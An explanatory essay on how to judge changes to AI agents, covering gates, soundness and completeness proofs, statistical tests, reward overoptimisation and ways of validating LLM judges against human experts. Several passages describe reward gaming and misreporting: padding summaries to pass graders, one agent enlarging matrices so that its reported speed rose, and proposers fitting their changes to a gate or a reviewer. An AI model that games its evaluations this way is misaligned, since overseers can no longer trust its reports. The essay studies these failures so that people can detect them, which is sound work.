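# Human judgement as the evaluator of changes to AI agents

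## What it means to judge a change to an agent

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and code that let it act, for instance by searching the web, editing files or issuing a refund. Everything in the agent except the model's weights (the numbers set by training) is its harness, which some writers call the "scaffold". In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They leave out the state of the current run, such as a half-finished plan, which is normally lost when the run ends.

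An agent change is an edit that persists into later runs. An agent that revises a bad plan halfway through a task has changed in this sense only if it also saves the lesson, for example in a memory file that it will load next week. The edit may be to the weights, the prompt, the memory, a tool, a permission (say, the largest refund that the agent may issue alone) or a skill, which is a routine that the agent stores and reuses. It may also be to the evaluator, meaning whatever turns a piece of work into a quality signal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and put 318 of them in a category for work that improves the evaluator. A small edit to the evaluator can matter a good deal, because the evaluator determines which later edits are kept.

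Developers have long made such edits by hand. Software now writes many of them, and research on the subject has grown quickly. In the core of Chen and colleagues' sample, the number of papers rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Their search favours recent work, so the actual growth was probably less steep.

### The improvement loop

When software proposes the edits, the work usually runs as a loop, as in *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026). The system runs the current agent on a fixed set of development tasks and records each run's tool calls, errors and final output. It scores each run with an exact check where one exists, such as a unit test or a check on the output's format, and otherwise with an LLM judge, a language model that grades an agent's output. The judge receives the grading criteria and the record of the run but not the agent's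 prompt or code, so that it describes faults ("missing a required step") rather than their causes. A script counts the faults by type, and a language model uses that count to write one edited version of the agent. The system runs the edited version on the same tasks, then promotes or discards it.

Until promotion, the edited version is a proposal. A person or a program has written it and may have tested it, but it has no effect on the live agent. The verdict is the decision to accept the change, reject it or leave it undecided. The gate is the step that must return an accepting verdict before activation, which makes the change take effect in the live agent. In Zhang's loop, activation follows automatically from the verdict, and every candidate is either accepted or rejected. In principle, a gate could require a proof that the change raises expected future reward, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel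 machine, a theoretical design from 2003, but practical gates test the change on a sample of tasks instead.

### Why a change is harder to judge than an answer

A bad line in an agent's prompt goes into every run until someone removes it, so it can do more harm than a single bad answer. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming agent, telling the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After the release, engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it. A reviewer reading any single reply would have been unlikely to find the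 fault, because short replies are often good and the loss showed up only across many tasks.

Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, point to a related trouble: a change to a prompt, model or interface can upset behaviour that developers had already accepted. An average score can conceal this. Zhang therefore counts flips, the individual tasks that go from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Writing P2F for the set of tasks that the old version passed and the new one fails, the regression rate is

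|P2F| / (number of tasks that the old version passed),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose an agent passes 120 of 200 tasks, and a proposal fixes 14 failures while breaking 8 tasks that used to work. The score rises from 60% to 63%. The regression rate is 8/120, or nearly 7%. Whether anyone should want this change depends on which eight tasks broke, and the score carries no information about that. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers in just this position, watching a composite benchmark score move by a few points with no idea why.

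Some flips are also due to chance, because an agent does not always do the same thing on the same task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries and therefore succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if that agent attempts a task once before and once after an edit that has no effect, there is a 19% chance (0.75 × 0.25) that it passes and then fails. A developer can measure how often such flips occur by testing a null edit, a change meant to have no effect. If a proposed change produces flips similar to those of a null edit, there is not yet enough evidence to judge it better or worse.

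### A case that a program can decide

Automated evaluation can still work, and it is well suited to code that must run faster but otherwise behave exactly as before. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models write programs and automated evaluators score them. The system made one core operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster.

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, set a stricter standard of correctness. They asked an agent for a faster version f′ of an existing function f and a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. They worked in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs mechanically. A proposal succeeded only if Lean accepted the proof and the timings showed a gain. One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers.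 The original tried both taking and skipping each number, which means 2ⁿ branches on an increasing list of n numbers. The agent replaced this with a table-based method that takes about n² steps, proved the two equivalent, and made the program more than 4,000 times faster. It found a faster version and proved it equivalent for 156 of 189 functions. The median speed-up over the whole set was about 12%.

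That figure would mean little without careful timing. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that in effect tested a null edit by timing 500 pairs of identical programs, and found an average apparent speed-up of 12%. So they ran nine paired trials for each function and alternated the order.

The verdict is believable here for three reasons. The old function defines what "correct" means, so nobody has to write or agree on a specification. The proof covers every input, so an agent gains nothing by special-casing the inputs it expects. Lean checks the proof in a fresh copy of the code, where the agent cannot have altered the original. Ordinary tests give weaker assurance. Ye and colleagues report an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-chip programs that one optimisation system had accepted.

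A function's speed is only a proxy score, a measurable number that stands in for the quality people care about. Users care about the whole application. When the agent rewrote 92 functions in 17 applications, the functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average and the applications 1.12 times as fast. This proxy is still a convenient one, because anyone can measure the gap by timing the application too.

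### Slow, subjective and easily gamed work

A proposed change to a research agent might edit its prompt so that it suggests riskier experiments. Whether those ideas are better depends on how the experiments turn out, which may take months to learn. If a result takes half a year and the loop that proposes changes writes one a day, about 180 proposals will accumulate before the first outcome is known, and the agent may have changed by then. The developers can wait, or they can score something available sooner, such as an LLM judge's rating of how promising an idea looks on paper. According to Chen and colleagues, automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, which is a reason to be cautious about the quicker option. They also distinguish checking a result from choosing which questions deserve checking, and a faster test of results would not help with that choice.

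People may disagree about a customer-support agent's result even when it is available at once. Anthropic sketches a test in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code can confirm that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns, but the test also covers whether the agent showed empathy. Suppose a new prompt makes the agent apologise once instead of three times. One experienced supervisor finds the new replies honest and brisk, and another finds them cold. More data would not prove either of them wrong. Anthropic's standard for a good test task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and judgements of tone will sometimes fall short of that however carefully someone words the question.

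Where experts mostly agree, a team can collect their verdicts on fixed cases and use them to check an LLM judge. These verdicts count as a reference set only if the team keeps them hidden from whatever proposes the changes, because a program that can see the experts' answers can fit its proposals to them.

The report writer graded by a checklist has a different weakness, which is that it can pass with a poor report. OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* works through a loop for an agent that summarises sections of a drug-approval document. Four graders score each summary. One looks for the exact names of chemicals that occur in the section, one gives full marks for a length within 20% of 100 words, one measures textual similarity to the source, and the last is an LLM judge with a rubric. A summary passes if three of the four graders pass it or if its average score reaches 0.85. A prompt could therefore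 tell the agent to copy a few sentences from the source, append every chemical name and stop at 100 words. The summary would get full marks for names and length, and its similarity score would probably be high. It could fail the LLM judge for omitting the one finding that a regulator needs and still pass on the other three graders. OpenAI reports no such case, but the rule permits it. In OpenAI's sample scores, a summary with only half of the expected chemical names passes overall because the other three graders pass it.

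This is gaming, which means raising a proxy score without improving what it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. It can happen even when the score doesn't depend on a checklist of words. In an experiment from *VibeCodeHPC* (2025), agents were instructed to speed up matrix multiplication at a fixed matrix size of 2,048. One agent working alone enlarged the matrices step by step to 16,384 and reported 8,898 billion operations per second. Larger matrices can keep the hardware busier, so this figure can rise even if the code is no faster at the assigned size.

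### Labelling outputs, judging changes, authorising activation

When the score cannot settle the matter, the usual answer is to bring in a person. That can mean quite different jobs.

A person who labels outputs rates one piece of work at a time. In OpenAI's example, reviewers give summaries a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add comments, such as a request for bullet points. Software turns the feedback into a new prompt, tests it, and replaces the old prompt once the combined score passes a target such as 0.8. If the software runs out of retries, it alerts the engineers. So people may give feedback in every round without anyone reading the new prompt or deciding that it should replace the old one.

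To judge a change to an agent is to compare the agent before and after the change, over many cases, and decide which version is better. Labels help, but someone must still decide how much of one benefit to give up for another. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter delays on most tasks, which it considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and on April 7 Anthropic reversed the change, later calling the original decision "the wrong tradeoff". By Anthropic's account, it had weighed the measurements wrongly, though the measurements themselves may have been sound.

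Authorising activation means deciding whether a change should take effect now, in this system, and who will be responsible for it. A wider refund permission might do well on every test and still need approval from whoever is responsible for the money. Accepting a new version also leaves open when and how to release it. Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated a research system whose agents worked for long stretches. A new release could reach agents in the middle of a task, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic across gradually.

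The common labels for human involvement do not separate these jobs very well. Chen and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" when a person reviews each change, and "human-on-the-loop" when an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Nearly all the work they surveyed falls under "human-on-the-loop", a label that applies whether or not the same person audits the outcomes and controls deployment.

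Sometimes the same person judges a change and authorises it in one sitting. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies DeepMind's system to code that computes on encrypted data. Automated scoring picks the best program, then a human programmer reviews it and merges it into the library. An automatic check that the new code is equivalent to the old could reduce these reviews, though the paper calls that an unsolved research problem. Ye and colleagues obtained proofs for functions written in Lean that perform no input or output, which differ considerably from encryption code running on Google's own chips.

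## What theory says an automated gate can guarantee

To replace the human reviewer altogether, a gate would have to accept every change that improves the agent and reject every change that doesn't. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no fully automated gate can guarantee both for every possible change.

They treat an agent as a program, so that a change replaces a program p with another program q. The true score J(p) stands for how good the agent really is, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate V is itself a program. It takes p and q, always finishes, and returns either "accept" or "reject". Two definitions follow:

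- V is sound if, whenever it accepts, J(q) > J(p). A sound gate makes no false acceptances.
- V is complete if, whenever J(q) > J(p), it accepts. A complete gate misses no improvements.

Either property is trivial to get alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

### A change that depends on its own verdict

The proof of Theorem 1 uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and suppose there is a gate V that is both sound and complete.

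Let q be a program that first runs V on the proposal to replace p with q itself. If V accepts, q outputs 0 and scores 0, which is no better than p, so V has accepted a non-improvement and is not sound. If V rejects, q outputs 1 and scores 1, so V has rejected a real improvement and is not complete. V must return one of these verdicts, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

The program q can refer to its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that such programs exist. A familiar example is a program that prints its own source code.

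The argument also works for any other score that depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, as long as one achievable behaviour scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide a non-trivial fact about the behaviour of all programs. They also prove that no software can do an apparently easier job, which is to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. This is impossible even for software that can read the code that generates the list, because one of the proposals can be a program like q.

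A prompt-editing program is unlikely to write q. The practical counterpart is a proposer that learns what the gate accepts by querying it, tracking past verdicts or reading the reviewer's comments, and then fits its changes to the gate. The construction fails if the proposer gets no feedback from the gate and cannot model it, but an improvement loop usually depends on that feedback.

These are worst-case results. Every gate gets at least one change wrong, but the theorem doesn't establish how often such changes occur, so a gate could be unsound in this sense and still work well for a company for years.

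No coin-flipping gate can always finish, accept every true improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accept anything else with probability at most 1/3. Because such a gate would finish however the coins land, it would have only finitely many possible sequences of flips for any given p and q. A second program could run the gate on every sequence, work out the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate with no randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

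Keeping the gate's code secret helps in a more limited way. A proposer that cannot see the code cannot construct q from it, but q still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. Secrecy is a reasonable defence against a particular proposer, but it does not strengthen the guarantee.

### Accepting only what can be proved

A designer can keep soundness and give up completeness. The classic example is the Gödel machine, which must prove that a change to its code is worthwhile before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Each proof must show that making the rewrite now is better than keeping the current code, with the option of searching for a better rewrite, so the machine does not simply take the first small gain it finds. The proofs start from axioms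 that describe the hardware, the initial code, the utility function, and whatever is known about the environment.

However, the machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system of axioms. Others have proofs that are too long to find in the time available. Moser and colleagues show that, for their simple score, a gate of this type misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that q is better than p requires proving that p fails, and p may fail by running forever. Watching p for a finite time cannot confirm that it will never stop, and no sound proof system can prove this in every case where it is true.

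Ye and colleagues' loop for Lean programs is similar, on a smaller scale. Some of the 33 functions without a proven speed-up may well have faster versions that the agent did not find, or found but could not prove equivalent.

Schmidhuber played down this limitation, writing that where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems right if the aim is certainty, but people accept changes on evidence, and are sometimes wrong. A supervisor who compares two sets of refund replies, for example, isn't looking for certainty, and nobody has written down a utility function for empathy from which a proof could start.

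### Statistical evidence in place of proof

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The gate runs the old and new agents on the same fresh cases and accepts the new one only if the evidence of a gain is strong enough. The designer first chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, and each test may use up part of it. One rule allows the k-th test δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances (δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on) add up to no more than δ however long the loop runs.

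This is a strong promise, and it is expensive to keep. In the simplest version of the test, with scores between 0 and 1, the gate accepts if the average gain over n cases exceeds

√(2 ln(1/α) / n),

where α is the allowance for that test. With 200 cases and an allowance of 5%, the new agent has to beat the old one by more than 17 percentage points. If the designer spreads the 5% evenly over 30 tests, the threshold rises to 25 points. An agent that went from 60% to 63% would need about 6,700 cases to pass, even with the whole 5% spent on that one decision. Sharper tests need fewer cases, but small gains remain costly to confirm, especially if an expert has to grade each case by hand.

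Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates over 30 rounds of changes to an agent's harness. They used two language models and three sets of tasks (two question answering, one programming), with 200 examples for the gate and 300 held back for the final test. A greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the score on the gate's own examples, did badly on soundness, since on average 45.59% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. Two gates built on Wu and colleagues' approach were too strict. One never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all the runs.

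Their own gate, TRUST, gives a weaker guarantee so that it can accept more changes. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are worse by more than a set tolerance, rather than the chance of any false acceptance. In the experiment, only 2.78% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. The formal guarantee was much looser, and under the experiment's settings it allowed up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lose 10 points or more. TRUST also accepted only 11% to 21% of the real improvements it evaluated, depending on the setting.

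The final scores were closer than the error rates would suggest. Averaged over the six combinations of model and task, agents gained 24.8 points under TRUST and 23.6 under the greedy gate. The greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six. Many of its mistakes must have done little harm, or later changes made up for them. A team that can tolerate a few small setbacks may not need a strict gate. A strict gate is easier to justify where a single bad change could do lasting damage, such as a change to a refund permission.

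*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe over an endless series of rounds. A designer would like the total risk to stay finite while the expected number of accepted improvements grows without limit. The paper proves that a classifier cannot achieve both if the risk allowed in round n shrinks like 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1.

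These tests account for chance variation in the sample. They assume that the score measures the right thing and that the proposed change cannot alter the evaluator. If the score is a poor proxy, collecting more cases only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

### What a time limit restores, and how the score can drift

Moser and colleagues also prove that a gate can reliably find improvements if it considers a fixed number of proposals and gives each one a fixed amount of time to be generated and to run. The gate can then try them all and return the first one that scores higher than the current agent. It never returns a non-improvement, and it finds an improvement if the list contains one. The program q is no longer a problem, because it has to run the whole gate before it can answer, which takes longer than its time limit, so it scores 0.

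Both guarantees concern the time-limited score, which counts an answer only if it arrives before the deadline. The true score counts correct answers however long they take. Proposition 2 shows that the time-limited score can go up at every step while the true score goes down.

A hypothetical agent solves all ten of its tasks, but always just after the deadline. Its true score is 10 and its time-limited score is 0. The first update makes the agent solve one task before the deadline but give a wrong answer on another. The time-limited score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update. The next four updates do the same with other tasks.

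| Accepted updates | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate makes no error by its own standard in any of the five rounds, and the example involves no self-reference or attempt to deceive. The gate treats a late correct answer the same as a wrong one, so it does not detect what the agent is losing.

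The example is artificial, and it puts a floor under the true score that real cases may lack. Any answer that is correct within the time limit is also correct without it, so the true score can fall only until it meets the time-limited score. The checklist score for written reports provides no such floor.

Moser and colleagues advise keeping the ordinary limit for speed and occasionally re-testing with a larger one. In the example, re-testing with a longer deadline after the third update would show 7 correct answers. Comparing that figure with the original agent's 10 as well as the previous version's 8 is useful, because a loss of one task in ten is easy to put down to chance. It is less clear how often to re-test, and Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the drift can grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule.

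A longer deadline also helps only when the ordinary test needs more time. The research agent's experiments take six months, so the equivalent of a larger budget is to wait for some of the results. But no amount of extra running time will settle whether one apology from the support agent is better than three.

### Goodhart's law as a curve

Proposition 2 establishes that drift is possible, but not how much to expect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier tried to measure something similar in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), where they fitted a formula to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

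They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. One way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection: generate n answers to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. A larger n means harder selection. The authors measured how far selection had moved the outputs from those of the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward followed

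R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The reward climbs at first, and then the bd term takes over. Setting the derivative a − 2bd to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the result is worse than no selection at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 lowers the true reward to about 0.66, even though the predicted reward of the chosen answer is higher. The authors chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fit the measured results.

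Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the true reward falls mainly because selection pushes outputs beyond the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may favour length even where extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the predicted reward would not explain the fall under the simplest assumptions, such as normally distributed rewards and noise. Harder selection would then pick out more lucky noise, making the gains smaller than predicted, but the true reward would still rise.

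The "true" reward was itself a language model. Human labels cost too much to collect in the quantity needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the data for smaller ones in place of humans. The curve therefore describes how one model's score diverges from another's, and it applies to selecting answers. A loop that writes many prompts and keeps the top scorer is similar, but its constants are unknown, so d = a/(2b) can't be used to decide when to stop it.

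Later work has also used a model's preferences in place of human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. It found that the 2022 paper's formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b log d), fit the results well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more selection a reward model can bear if it learns from more comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

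√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Selecting harder helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that it risks making things worse. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm did about equally well.

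The authors leave tests with human preferences to future work, so it is unknown whether the relation holds for expert verdicts. If it does, it is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a proxy safe by collecting more verdicts. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%.

Collecting fresh labels may be a better use of the same effort. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their reinforcement-learning formula to calculate the effect of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model at k points during training, instead of once at the start. If a and b stay the same each time, the final reward rises by bd log k. Like re-testing with a larger budget, this periodically returns the loop to a better source of judgement than its everyday score.

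### The exemption for human review

A gate that consults a person falls outside Moser and colleagues' theorems, which apply only to procedures that a computer can carry out and that always finish. Moser and colleagues call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole" and recommend occasional human grounding.

The exemption for human reviewers follows from the definition of a gate and does not depend on how well the person judges. It covers both an expert who spends a week with the new agent and a tired reviewer who approves everything. In the second case it means little, because a program could also approve everything, and any rule a program can follow is either unsound or incomplete. The same is true of a reviewer who works through a checklist that software could complete. A person adds something when they use evidence that the automated test lacks, for instance by calling the customer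 whose refund went wrong.

A proposer can learn to please a human reviewer, as it can an automated gate, because it sees which changes the reviewer accepts and may see the comments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge as a limit of their work that labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their curve leaves out this error, so the gap between the score and what people wanted could be wider with real people.

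Theories that do include a human judge tend to assume that human judgement has the properties they require. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. It represents human judgement as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions with some randomness. Each answer is independent of the others, even when the same question is repeated. A theorem built on this assumption can show that a procedure uses the answers well, but not that the answers themselves are good.

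The independence assumption also matters. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if the same fluent summary misleads all five, the vote is no better than asking one of them.

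## Tests for deciding whether an automated verdict can be trusted

A human reviewer costs time and makes mistakes, so it makes sense to use one only where a score is not good enough to decide. Four tests help a team find out where that is:

- Delay: does the true outcome arrive within one turn of the loop?
- Agreement: do experts agree with each other well enough for a correct verdict to exist?
- Substitution: does the LLM judge match the experts as well as another expert would?
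- Pressure: does the score still track expert verdicts after the loop has selected changes to raise it, and does the gate reject bad changes that someone has planted?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five similar conditions that make it easy to train AI on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the result correlates tightly with quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Shared standards correspond to the agreement test, speed to the delay test, and tight correlation to the substitution test. The other two conditions affect how fast a loop can learn, but not whether its verdicts are right.

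Wei's list has no equivalent of the pressure test. He wants to predict which tasks AI will master, and he observes that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". This is also a hazard for a gate, because a score that correlates well with quality on an agent's current outputs may correlate badly on its outputs after fifty rounds of selection.

### Delay

Wei's standard of a few seconds is stricter than most improvement loops need. A loop that proposes one change a day can wait an hour for a result. When a support agent issues a refund, the payment system records it almost at once, so the loop can use that outcome without a judge. The pressure test still applies, because an agent could complete more refunds by paying customers who are not entitled to them.

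Wei's example at the other extreme is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. The research agent's experiments fall between these extremes, so its developers may prefer an earlier signal, such as an expert's rating of each idea.

An expert's rating of a research idea is a forecast. Five chemists who agree that an idea is promising may all be wrong, and an automated judge that matches them perfectly will then be wrong too. The agreement and substitution tests can't detect this. A better check is to have the experts and the judge rate the original proposals for finished experiments without seeing the results, then compare their ratings with the results. The results should be unpublished, since published ones may be in a language model's training data.

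Preparation can make some checks faster. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of test cases for a program. For the report writer, experts could read 200 source documents in advance and list the findings a regulator would need from each. Checking a new report would then take seconds, although such a checklist could still be gamed.

### Agreement

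The share of cases on which two experts agree can be misleading. Suppose two supervisors each pass 90% of support replies. Even if they handed out their verdicts at random, they would agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The usual correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the supervisors actually agree on 85% of replies, their corrected agreement is only about 0.17.

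*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings. It recommends testing a judge only where human agreement is at least 0.2. In the paper's simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of the paper's datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs. This is awkward for improvement loops, because the natural way to judge a change is to ask people whether they prefer the new output to the old one.

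A figure of 0.2 is a low minimum. At that level the experts agree somewhat, but any single verdict may still be a poor guide to what the other experts would decide.

Low agreement can result from untrained annotators, unclear guidelines or inherently subjective tasks (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*). A team can deal with the first two by training people, rewriting the question and measuring again. Splitting the question up often helps, because supervisors who disagree about whether a reply is "good" may agree about whether it answers the customer and whether it is polite.

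If the human reviewers still disagree, they probably want different things from the agent. Averaging their verdicts would not produce a correct answer that an automated judge could learn to predict, so whoever is responsible for the service has to choose between them. Sometimes the disagreement follows group lines, for example if supervisors in two countries have different ideas of courtesy. Omar and colleagues suggest then testing the judge separately against each group, because a judge that matches the pooled verdicts may agree mainly with the larger group.

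### Substitution

Even good experts differ, so an automated judge that matches them 80% of the time may be excellent or poor, depending on how often the experts match each other. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge's chance-corrected agreement with people ranged from 0.17 to 0.36, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.69.

Calderon and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical procedure called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. Suppose three supervisors (Ana, Ben and Chloe) and an LLM judge each mark the same 100 replies as pass or fail.

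The procedure first leaves Ana out. For each reply, it calculates what share of the remaining supervisors agreed with Ana and what share agreed with the judge. If Ben, Chloe and the judge all passed a reply that Ana failed, the judge did better on that reply. Let ρ(judge) be the proportion of replies on which the judge did at least as well as Ana, and ρ(Ana) the proportion on which she did at least as well as the judge, so ties count towards both.

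The next step is to apply a cost allowance, ε, because a judge is much cheaper than a person. The judge beats Ana if there is statistically significant evidence that

ρ(judge) > ρ(Ana) − ε.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The significance test is a paired t-test over the replies.

The procedure then repeats the comparison once without Ben and once without Chloe. Because the judge has three chances to win by luck, the procedure applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which here limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. Finally, it computes the winning rate, the share of annotators that the judge beats. The judge passes if this rate is at least 0.5.

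The allowance ε lets a judge pass even when it is clearly a worse annotator than the humans. Suppose that Ana and the judge do equally well on 80 replies, Ana is closer to her colleagues on 15, and the judge is closer on 5. Then ρ(Ana) = 0.95 and ρ(judge) = 0.85, but with ε = 0.2 the p-value is about 0.012. If the results for Ben and Chloe are the same, all three p-values are below the corrected threshold of 0.027, and the judge passes with a winning rate of 1. If each of the three had instead been closer on 16 replies and the judge on 4, the p-values would have been about 0.034, and the judge would have failed. Passing therefore means that the judge is an acceptable trade-off, and with 100 items the result can depend on one reply.

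The original test compares the judge with each annotator individually, which is difficult when many people each label only a few items. Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers who proposed the original test, replace these comparisons with a panel. They repeatedly draw three human verdicts on each item, substitute the judge's verdict for one of them, and measure how much the panel's disagreement increases. By default, the judge passes if there is good evidence that the increase is less than 10%.

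The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With each judge's best prompting method, the number rose to 95. Choosing the best of several prompts gives a judge extra chances to pass by luck, so a team that does this should confirm the result on new items.

No judge passed on the Loneliness dataset, even though human agreement there was 0.90, the highest of any dataset. There is also some evidence that the test picks out accurate judges. On an image-labelling dataset with known correct answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But labelling small images is very different from judging an agent's tone, and a test that relies on people's verdicts cannot reveal a bias they share.

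Testing each quality separately makes sense because a judge that passes on politeness may fail on empathy. In Calderon and colleagues' data on emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

Test results can mislead when faults are rare. In one set of news summaries, people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. The model that came out best on consistency also gave top scores very often, but its overall correlation with human ratings was only 0.12. Similarly, if 95% of support replies are fine, a judge that passes nearly everything could do well while missing most of the faulty ones. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer labels.

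These tests depend on the reference set containing real expert verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 reference cases, and that a model calibrated on those experts labelled the other 39. An automated judge's agreement with such a set therefore mostly measures its agreement with another model.

### Pressure

The alternative annotator test uses a random sample of outputs, so its result applies to outputs like those in the sample. An improvement loop changes what the outputs are like and keeps the changes that score best.

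Suppose the judge wrongly passes any reply that quotes the refund policy in full, whether or not it answers the customer. If one ordinary reply in 100 quotes the full policy, the fault barely affects the judge's test results. If a proposed change then makes the agent quote it every time, every reply passes. The judge is no worse than when it was tested, but its error now affects all replies instead of 1% of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve for Goodhart's law describes the same effect when a system selects answers by predicted reward.

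Some changes are also easier to make than others. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation in which nine language models revised drafts in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. Faithfulness to the original improved less, and less consistently. If a judge is better at noticing style than faithfulness, a loop built on such revisions could raise scores a lot while improving the translations only a little.

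A team can check the judge directly by running the original agent and versions from different stages of the loop, such as rounds 10, 20 and 30, on the same new tasks. Experts then grade the outputs without knowing which version produced them. If the judge's pass rate has risen from 62% to 80% but the experts' pass rate has risen only from 55% to 58%, most of the apparent gain is not real. The sample should include the highest-scoring versions, because they are the most likely to exploit a fault in the judge.

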